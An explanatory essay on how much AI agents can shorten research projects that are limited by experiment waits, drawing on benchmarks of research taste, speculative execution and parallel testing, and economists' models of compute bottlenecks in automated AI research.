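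The larger gap is that the only waiting in these tasks is for a computer to finish, and the researchers usually gave each agent its own machine. Eight agents with a GPU each can run about eight times as many experiments as one agent, but they would have to queue if they shared a single GPU. No agent had to wait for a delivery, a chemical reaction or an official's signature, so the speedups apply to the labor in a project and to any computing that can run in parallel.

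In the coating project, a team that did the 10 days of labor 2.2x as fast would finish in 34.5 days instead of 40. With a speedup of 17x, the highest figure here, it would finish in 30.6 days.

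## How can a wait be shortened when more labor does not help?

The coating project takes 30 days however many agents work on it: 12 for the experiment, 10 for shipping and 8 for the safety office. To finish sooner, the team has to change the waits themselves. It can run two at once, start a step before knowing the result it depends on, learn more from each round of testing, or replace a slow test with a quick one.

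### Overlapping waits

Suppose the shipment brings the machine parts that the factory will coat, and the order doesn't depend on the result of the experiment. The team can then place the order on the day the experiment starts, and the parts arrive two days before it ends. This cuts the project from 40 days to 30, as much as infinitely fast labor would. If the team also uses agents ten times as fast as people, the project takes 21 days, a speedup of 1.9x.

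Two waits that run at the same time take as long as the longer one, so overlapping them saves at most the length of the shorter one. For example, a team can order parts while an experiment is still running, but it then pays for them earlier and may not need them if the experiment fails.

Some AI training also alternates between two stages: the model writes answers to practice problems, then the training program adjusts the model according to how good the answers were. Normally each stage waits for the other, and the whole batch waits for the longest answer. *MOLT* (2026) describes a system that runs both stages at the same time. On a small model with 16 GPUs, it completed 12,000 adjustments in 68.55 hours instead of 164.77, a speedup of 2.4x. Overlapping two stages can at most halve the time, so part of the gain must have come from no longer waiting for the longest answer. With overlap, the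 model learns partly from answers that a slightly older version of it wrote, but this did little harm here. After 6,000 adjustments, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.80% with overlap and 48.91% without.

Steps can overlap only if they don't depend on each other, and agents rarely have two such steps in a row. *SPORK* (2026) found that agents spent 16% to 37% of their time waiting for tools such as search engines and databases. But on two common benchmarks, only 15% to 25% of tool calls could have run at the same time as the previous call.

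### Starting the next step on a guess

A step that depends on an unknown result can start early if someone guesses the result. Computer processors routinely do this, using a technique called speculative execution. When a program branches on a condition that the processor has not yet computed, the processor follows the more likely branch and discards the work if the guess was wrong.

Let W be the length of the wait, D the length of the next step and p the probability that the guess is right. One after the other, they take W + D. If the step starts on a correct guess at the beginning of the wait, they take only as long as the longer of the two. After a wrong guess, the step has to start again when the real result arrives, and undoing the mistake may take some extra time, C. On average:

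expected saving = p × (the smaller of W and D) − (1 − p) × C

Suppose the safety office agrees to begin its eight-day review during the experiment, on the assumption that the planned coating thickness will turn out to be right. If the chance of this is 70% and withdrawing a wrong application takes two days, the expected saving is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5 days. With fast agents and the shipment already on its way, the project takes 13 days if the assumption is right and 23 if it is wrong. The average is 16 days, 24% less than the 21 days the project takes if the review waits for the experiment.

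In this example, guessing is worthwhile on average if the guess is more than 20% likely to be right. Covid-19 vaccine developers took a similar risk when they overlapped the phases of their trials.

The formula also shows why a fast agent gains little from doing its own next step early. If agents need a few hours to analyze the experiment, starting on a guess saves at most those few hours. Guessing saves more time when the step after the wait is long, especially when it is another wait. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents that work at a computer terminal. When the model's writing speed rose from 50 to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, the maximum time saving from perfect guesses of the next action fell from 43.3% to 25.7%.

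*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to several kinds of agent. While the agent waits for a slow model, a database or a person to respond, a fast model guesses the response, and the agent starts the step that would follow each guess. In chess games between AI players, the waiting player guessed the opponent's move and started working out replies. With three guesses per move, one was right 54.7% of the time, and play took 19.5% less time. In a simulated online shop, the fast model correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the database calls that the customer's next message would require.

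Predicting one step ahead can at most halve the time, because at best the steps run in pairs. Predicting further ahead could save more, but a long chain of guesses is rarely all correct. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, five in a row will all be right only about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues found that predicted actions matched the real ones 20.9% of the time for one step, 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five. Their system therefore skips the steps in between and predicts only a slow action that is likely to come up later. It runs that action in an isolated copy of the computer and uses the result if the agent later requests the action and the files have not changed. Combined with guesses about results, this cut total time by 11.8% to 32.5% in replays of recorded work. The choice of which actions to predict matters because 17% of the calls accounted for 97% of the tool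 time.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents run predicted commands during builds and tests. On 18 long programming tasks, tools took up between 3.6% and 74% of the running time, so the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law ranged from 1.04x to 3.84x. The actual speedups ranged from 1.03x to 2.07x and averaged 1.27x. About 42% of the predicted commands were usable, and the researchers estimate that the method is no longer worthwhile below about 20%.

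These systems guess only where they can discard the result if the guess is wrong. TomasuLLM keeps network messages and final submissions in their normal order, and *Speculate with Memory* (2026) limits early starts to actions that only read information. Physical projects have fewer ways to undo a step. A buyer may be able to return the wrong parts, but a builder cannot take back the concrete poured for a foundation.

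### Running more tests per round

Suppose, as another invented example, that the coating cracks above a certain curing temperature, which lies in one of 1,000 narrow intervals. Each test takes 12 days and shows whether the threshold is above or below the temperature tested. A team that can run one test at a time starts in the middle and halves the range in every round, so it needs ten rounds. With nine tests per round, it can divide the range into ten parts each time and needs only three. In general, m tests divide the range into m + 1 parts, so for n intervals:

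rounds = log n / log(m + 1), rounded up

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 120 days |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 60 days |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 36 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 24 days |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 12 days |

The first eight extra tests per round save 84 days. The next 990 save only 24.

A better plan cannot avoid these diminishing returns. Snir (1985) showed in *On Parallel Searching* that p processors can search a sorted table of n entries in a number of steps proportional to log n / log p, if they can all read the same entry at once. *Lower Bounds*, Räcke's lecture slides, gives a matching minimum, proportional to log n / log(p + 1).

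How much parallel testing helps depends on what each result reveals about the other options. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020) distinguishes between searching sorted and unsorted lists. If the team has 1,000 unrelated coatings and only one works, the search is like that of an unsorted list, because a failed test gives no information about the rest. Running ten tests per round instead of one then cuts the maximum number of rounds tenfold, from 1,000 to 100. Other problems gain almost nothing from parallel testing. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) constructs problems that require finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with many dimensions and sharp creases. For the hardest of these, even a very large number of tests per round does not meaningfully reduce the number of rounds.

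Machine-learning experiments often fall somewhere in between. SkyPilot, which develops software for launching computing jobs, gave an agent 16 GPUs to improve a small language model through five-minute training runs. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours. It reached its best result nine times as fast as a simulated agent with one GPU, which needed about 72 hours. It could test six model widths at once instead of one after another. But it also ran nine times as many experiments per hour, so the speedup is not evidence that it needed fewer experiments. A real agent with one GPU might have needed fewer than the simulated one, because it could learn from each run before choosing the next. The first 200 or so experiments produced three quarters of the improvement, and the last 200 produced almost none.

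An agent must also be able to manage the extra runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could launch several training runs at once did worse than agents that ran them in sequence, because the parallel agents spent their time debugging the coordination.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

Long before a test ends, the team can often tell that it will fail. If a coating cracks on day 3 of a 12-day experiment, the team can start the next attempt nine days sooner.

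*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time agents lose by letting training runs continue after their outcome is clear. Agents were given four simulated GPUs that replayed recorded training runs at their original speed. One task was to decide which of nine optimizers (methods of adjusting a model during training) was fast enough and reached a lower error than the current one. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 available training runs to the end and gave the right answer after 19.0 hours. But eight of the nine optimizers could have been ruled out within their first half hour of training. A schedule that stopped them at that point took 4.0 hours, a speedup of 4.8x, though it benefited from knowing in advance which optimizer would pass. Without that knowledge, a schedule that allowed every optimizer five runs but stopped each run once its outcome was clear would have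 taken 6.5 hours.

The GPUs were busy for 93% of the 19 hours, so monitoring their use alone would have revealed little wrong. Telling agents to keep the GPUs busy did not solve the problem, and on this task it led them to run more unnecessary experiments. Agents wasted less time when they wrote a plan naming, for each candidate, the result that could rule it out with the least compute, and an ordinary program cancelled runs that were no longer needed. Across five models, these changes removed 82% of the extra time. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents wasted time, so the typical saving in research may be smaller.

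Early stopping matters most when experiments compete for equipment. With 50 GPUs, all 50 runs would have finished in less than two and a half hours without it. Early stopping can't help when every result is needed. Another task required a table of 40 evaluations, one of which took 8.1 hours. The best schedule started that one first and finished everything in about nine hours. On tasks of this kind, agents typically didn't start the longest evaluation until more than three hours in, and most of the GPUs sat idle while it finished.

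Deciding when there is enough evidence to stop can be harder. In a comparison of three optimizers, a schedule with checks at fixed points needed 24 of the 49 available runs, but many agents planned no checks and ran all 49. Checking constantly and stopping at the first apparent difference, however, makes false results more likely. Stopping early can also rule out a method that learns slowly at first but would have turned out best.

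### Using a quicker stand-in

A smaller or simulated experiment can help a team choose what to test in full. Engineers heat batteries to age them in weeks instead of years, although heat can also cause failures that would not happen in normal use. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed having many agents tune small models and try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones (Fortune, 2026).

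Suppose a laboratory can run one 12-day test at a time, and one coating in ten passes. Finding a good coating takes ten tests on average, or 120 days. If a one-day test lets through every good coating and an equal number of bad ones, the laboratory needs an average of ten quick tests and two full ones, which take 34 days, a speedup of 3.5x. If the quick test also rejects half of the good coatings, the laboratory needs 20 quick tests and three full ones, or 56 days. Wrong rejections are hard to notice because nobody runs the full test on a rejected coating.

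Even a small difference between the stand-in and the real test can change which option wins. SkyPilot's agent tried ideas on one type of GPU and confirmed the best on a slightly faster type, which completed more training steps in five minutes. One setting sometimes won on the slower GPUs but consistently lost on the faster ones. The five-minute limit also counted against deeper models, which could not complete enough steps and might have done better in a longer run.

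A prediction can sometimes replace the test. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked language models which of two machine-learning programs would score higher, without running either. The best model was right 61.5% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, and accuracy at picking the best program from a longer list was only 31.1%. The model tended to be right more often when it was more confident. An agent that used such predictions to decide what to run still reached good solutions six times as fast. Even predictions this weak can save a lot of time when a single run may take up to nine hours.

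*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and its final score. On 1,700 new programs, the prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The agent uses the prediction instead of running the program, unless the model's confidence is low or the predicted score would be a new best. With 12 hours per task, agents guided by these predictions scored up to 22.1% higher on average than an agent without them, and spent less time on real runs. But the model learned from about 497,000 programs written for the same 17 tasks. In a new field, someone would have to run many slow experiments before a model could learn to predict their results.

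### Working on other projects in the meantime

An agent that cannot shorten a wait can still do other work during it. *Athanor* (2026) found that agents on a project to improve a language model were working for only about 9% of some 416 agent-hours and spent most of the rest waiting for jobs. In principle, each agent had time for about ten more projects like this one. But jobs already occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, so the other projects would have needed their own GPUs.

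As with the 30 coatings, extra projects raise throughput, the number of results per month, but don't shorten the elapsed time of any one project. A formula from the study of queues, known as Little's law, connects the two:

number of projects under way = throughput × average elapsed time

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that ten agents together completed 18.15 training experiments per hour, about eight times as many as one agent would. But if each agent always had one experiment under way, an experiment took 33 minutes on average, longer than the roughly 26 minutes a lone agent would have needed.

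Extra projects can also delay the first one if they share its equipment. In the simplest textbook queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is:

average elapsed time = average length of a job / (1 − share of time the equipment is in use)

If a test machine is in use half the time, a job that takes 12 days on average will be ready after 24 days. At 90% use, it will be ready after 120 days. A team that mainly wants one project finished can avoid most of this delay by moving that project to the front of the queue and fitting the others around it.

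## Can better choice of experiments make up for slow ones?

A team can also finish sooner by needing fewer experiments. If a project consists of similar rounds, one after another, then:

elapsed time = number of rounds × (waiting time per round + labor time per round)

Faster agents reduce only the labor, but running fewer rounds of experiments also reduces the waiting. Suppose the coating team expects to test ten recipes in turn, each with two days of labor and the usual 12-day experiment, for a total of 140 days. Agents that did the labor ten times as fast would cut the total to 122 days. A person who found a good recipe in five rounds would finish in 70 days, and agents that worked ten times as fast and also needed only five rounds would finish in 61.

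Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and at judging what the results show. Testing more recipes per round also saves rounds, but it takes more equipment.

### Measuring taste in GPU hours

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. Their eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance, but they describe one they didn't use. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to pick the 500 million from which a small model learns best.

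Two agents share the work so that the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the result. The tested model, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results but may not write or run experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports what happened without giving advice. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking while the GPU is idle counts only toward the 120-hour limit.

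Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually six times on each task. They recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and limits. The best attempt became the baseline, which is a stricter standard than the average expert's result.

If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 GPU hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2x. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, its multiplier is the time the expert needed to reach that lower score, divided by the model's 40 hours. Models far from human level are first compared with a model closer to their own level, and the result is then converted into a multiplier relative to the expert.

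A multiplier of 2x means half the time on the same hardware. This is different from taking the same time on half the hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra hours let a researcher learn from more results before choosing again, whereas extra GPUs only let more experiments run side by side. Someone with one GPU can run 24 experiments in sequence and learn from each before choosing the next. Someone with two GPUs can run the same 24 two at a time and finish in half the time, but can learn from results only 12 times.

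### Faster, but not much better

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3x, with a 95% interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. On average, it needed about 17 GPU hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The interval is wide mainly because the multipliers differ a lot between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

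Growth in the final score, regardless of the compute used, has not sped up in this way. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, the score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14.

Both trends can hold because scores rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model is always 0.1 ahead. The model reaches 1.0 in half the time but finishes only 10% higher. The measured figures fit this pattern: between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14, a factor of 1.6, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.28x to 2.30x, a factor of eight. Early in a run, when scores climb steeply, the same lead would save much less time. Some of the acceleration since December may therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the experts' curve, rather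 than from taste improving faster.

The compute multiplier matters to a team that wants to reach a known level of performance sooner. A team that wants the best result by a fixed date should expect a much smaller gain.

Agents can improve their choice of experiments by thinking more, including while they wait. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29x at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep writing while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often made numerical predictions of results beforehand and listed reasons to stop an experiment early. On six tasks it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain. If the effect is real, fast agents can shorten projects that are mostly waiting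 by planning during the waits.

### The advantage of quick feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick and reliable feedback. Scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes, and the scores vary little by chance. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so each used less than two GPU hours on average and a bad choice wasted little computing time. In the coating laboratory, 24 experiments run one after another would take more than nine months.

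Real research also often lacks a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data for checking progress on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favors the experts, who could see their scores.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Skipping repeats does little harm when the next result arrives in two hours, but in a laboratory where experiments are slow, a team could spend weeks following up a chance result.

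The tasks also don't test how well models choose which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, they had to assume that such unmeasured skills improve as fast as the measured ones.

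Agents seem better at proposing experiments than at ranking them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers, in sets of five, and rank each set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. The top-ranked experiment was the one that AI judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that an agent had written down first did about as well. The study did not compare the agents with humans. Ranking matters much more when each experiment takes a month than when a team can run all five in an afternoon.

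AI models' judgment during a research project may be improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour. A model that could see how each session ended rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model above the researcher's actual next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures don't show that models generally choose better than people.

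### Decisions in a real laboratory

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests slow science more directly. Its 20 tasks are drawn from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records available when the laboratory had to make a decision, and had to commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues graded the answers against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria.

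The agents did better at reading evidence than at acting on it. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying what something was, but 21% on those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activated the NF-κB signaling pathway, and nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. That mistake delays the test by a whole round in a laboratory that runs one experiment at a time, but causes no delay if the laboratory can run both experiments at once.

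Reilly and colleagues argue that the agents have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. But some of the hints were strong. In the NF-κB task, the hint was to give the top rank to the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander, which nearly gives the answer away.

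The scores may understate the agents' ability. The criteria come from the laboratory's decisions, not from the results of the alternatives, so an agent could lose points for an experiment that would have worked just as well. It is also hard to know how bad 41% is without scores from biologists who hadn't seen the decisions. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, offers to produce more such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them.

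Opus 5.5 can do well on one test and poorly on the other because the computer experiments involve a long series of decisions, with each result helping the researcher correct the last mistake, whereas the laboratory tasks involve a single decision made from incomplete records.

A comparison in chemistry suggests that the number of rounds matters. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews algorithms that fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next experiment. One earlier study compared such an algorithm with 50 expert chemists at raising the yield of a reaction, using recorded data. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher, but by the fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken them on average. The chemists' knowledge helped most when there was little data. Language models are trained on a lot of chemistry, so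 they may start better than this algorithm did, but the laboratory tasks give reason to doubt it.

The 2.3x multiplier therefore seems most likely to apply to slow problems that have a clear score and need many rounds, such as improving a recipe. It is less informative about projects in which the first two or three experiments decide the outcome.

### How few rounds are possible?

The compute multiplier is based on GPU hours, not rounds of experiments. With the same budget of 40 GPU hours, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the best experts about 49. Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time. In a laboratory that can test several samples together in the same 12 days, agents that work this way could save more time than the multiplier suggests. If the laboratory can test only one sample at a time, each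 group of samples would take several rounds.

However good the choices, a test reveals only so much. One with k possible outcomes can at best divide the remaining possibilities into k equal groups, so finding one of n equally likely answers takes, on average, at least this many tests in a row:

log n / log k

Halving the range with each test already finds the coating's cracking temperature among 1,000 intervals in about ten tests, the minimum when each test has two outcomes. Better taste in choosing experiments would therefore help only if it brought in new information. A chemist who could tell from theory that the answer lay in one of 32 intervals would need only five tests. A more informative test would also save rounds. If the pattern of cracks showed which tenth of the remaining range contained the threshold, three tests would be enough.

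How much better choices can help depends on how people choose experiments now. In comparisons collected by Adesiji and colleagues, algorithms reached a given result with a median of six times fewer experiments, but most of those comparisons were with random or evenly spaced tests. In a simple search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and an algorithm needed ten, a factor of only 1.3. Algorithms tended to have a larger advantage when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust at once. In simulations, random measurement error sharply increased the number of experiments needed for the most complicated problems.

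Researchers can skip an experiment if they already know how it will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much the scores vary by chance. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy that chance allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. That is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months.

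That doubling also has a limit. A project needs at least one round of experiments if someone has to see the final result work, so choosing experiments better can speed up a project that now takes ten rounds by at most a factor of ten. At Opus 5.5's average of 1.7 GPU hours per experiment, a model that matched the experts' 40-hour score on its first attempt would have a multiplier of about 24x. Starting from 2.3x and doubling every three months, models would reach 24x in about ten months. Any further gain would have to come from shorter experiments.

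Laboratory projects can be much closer to the limit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 chose mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. Once the model had a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to find a mixture that cut the cost by 40% from the previous best. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, or about 6,000 per round. With batches that large, even a perfect first choice would have saved only two of the three rounds, or about six weeks. In the original 40-day coating project, which has a single 12-day experiment, better choice saves no time unless the first attempt would have failed.

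## Would experiments and training runs hold back automated AI research?

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so agents could in principle do all of the labor, but much of the waiting would remain. An idea for a better model usually goes through a series of increasingly large experiments before a company uses it in a frontier training run, which produces the company's next leading model.

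*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the nonprofit Forethought, reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. They said small experiments are delayed mostly by the time it takes someone to write the code, so agents could speed these experiments up a lot. Large experiments are delayed mostly by waiting for the computers, and bugs add little delay because researchers usually find them at a smaller scale.

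The longest single wait is the training run for a frontier model. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), such a run took about three months in early 2025, and one to two years passed between frontier models. If all other work took no time, a company could produce a new model every three months, which is 4 to 8 times as often. To go faster, it would have to shorten the run or improve its models without a new run.

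Until recently, runs were getting longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown by about 1.4x per year since 2020. It also argued that this growth would soon stop being worthwhile. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start gives it more computing time but commits it to older algorithms and chips. If the run lasts T years and algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−gT). This is greatest when:

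T = 1/g

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The best length for a training run is then 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or about 8.6 months. If the trend since 2020 continued, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the reasoning behind the limit on run length. Past runs were shorter than most versions of the limit, but the post finds that two of the model's assumptions are false and that the data give little support to the model's account of how researchers behave. Even if the reasoning is right, it shows only the length beyond which a run is no longer worth extending.

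Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Five researchers' guesses

In the March 2024 interviews, Forethought asked the researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply research labor by 900, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would become between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that experiments already had to wait for computing power.

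By Amdahl's law, if labor became 30 times faster and nothing else changed, a guess of a 2x speedup implies that labor had made up about half of the elapsed time, and a guess of 20x implies 98%. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the view that experiments are the main limit. The high guesses make more sense if the copies would also learn more from each experiment.

The researchers disagreed about how much more could be gained by choosing experiments better. One thought people already choose well and that random variation in the results limits any further gain. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and the copies might find more of them. A third thought a lot could be saved by avoiding experiments that turn out to address the wrong question.

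The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since it consists of five people whom Forethought reached through its own contacts. Forethought considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. They also spoke before agents could do much research, so they had to guess what automated research would be like.

### A ceiling on the speedup

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a more precise argument for a limit. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The argument against it uses a standard economic formula, known as a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function:

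Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, all relative to today. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the starting point, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When ρ is negative, labor can only partly make up for missing compute.

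If compute stays fixed at K = 1 and labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32x. The same σ gives a lower ceiling here than in Kwa's formula for coding, because researchers can spend time saved on coding on other work, but saved labor doesn't produce more GPUs.

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Unlimited labor |
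|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.8x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 3.0x | 17x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 30x | 1,000x | no ceiling |

With ten times the labor, the speedup depends only modestly on ρ. A company could therefore get a good speedup from its first automated researchers and still not know whether it was close to a ceiling.

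The case for a low ceiling relies on estimates of ρ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about 6x. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2x and 100x. Ideas also get harder to find, so a company at its ceiling would need more and more experiments for each further advance, and with fixed compute its progress would slow again.

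Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a millionfold increase is very speculative. They also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

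Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize around the input they have the most of. A factory might need years to reorganize, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They could concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as the software that connects a model to its tools.

Perhaps the most important reply is that compute matters only because it allows experiments, and experiments can be made to use less compute. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same GPUs can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doubles K in the formula and raises the ceiling from 32x to 64x.

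Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means a ceiling would matter little at first but a great deal later. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that, within a year, software improvements alone will have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### The slow company

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Davidson's post that the ceiling depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the world had today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as other people. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that even billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster. But real companies, with only human employees, already make progress far faster than Bob would.

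The ceiling depends heavily on the weight given to compute. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 1,024x if compute has a quarter of the weight, 32x if it has half, and only 4.2x if it has three quarters. Arguing for a low ceiling therefore requires evidence that compute is already the scarcer input.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt compares three imaginary companies that each use 10 million GPU-years of computing power:

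| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Mixed, as at today's leading companies | As good as the world's 100 best |
| GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, a step of similar size, should also bring a speedup of at least 10x. Greenblatt's best guess is 20x. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why having fewer, slower researchers would slow progress severely when having more, faster ones would hardly help.

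One possible explanation is that companies already balance researchers and computing power. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests very little, but a hundred times the usual water doesn't grow a hundred times as much wheat. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much in AI, because the computing power available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and companies can't simply hire researchers who think faster.

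The comparison is less useful for judging elapsed time, because it leaves out the waiting that extra GPUs cannot shorten. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp might get from having 50 years to run its computers, and to assume that SlowCorp can split its computing across enough GPUs to fit it into a week. In calendar time, a three-month training run would still take up a quarter of AutomatedCorp's year, and its researchers would experience it as a wait of more than 12 years.

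### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Speedups of 20x are modest compared with those in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecast from April 2025. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need for each stage of progress without more computing power, then divided by a speedup from AI. In their median estimates, people would need 19 years to get from an AI that equals the best human researcher to one that is vastly better at AI research, and another 95 years to reach an AI much better than people at every kind of mental work. The forecast speedup was 25x at the start of the first stage, 250x at the start of the second and 2,000x at the end of the second.

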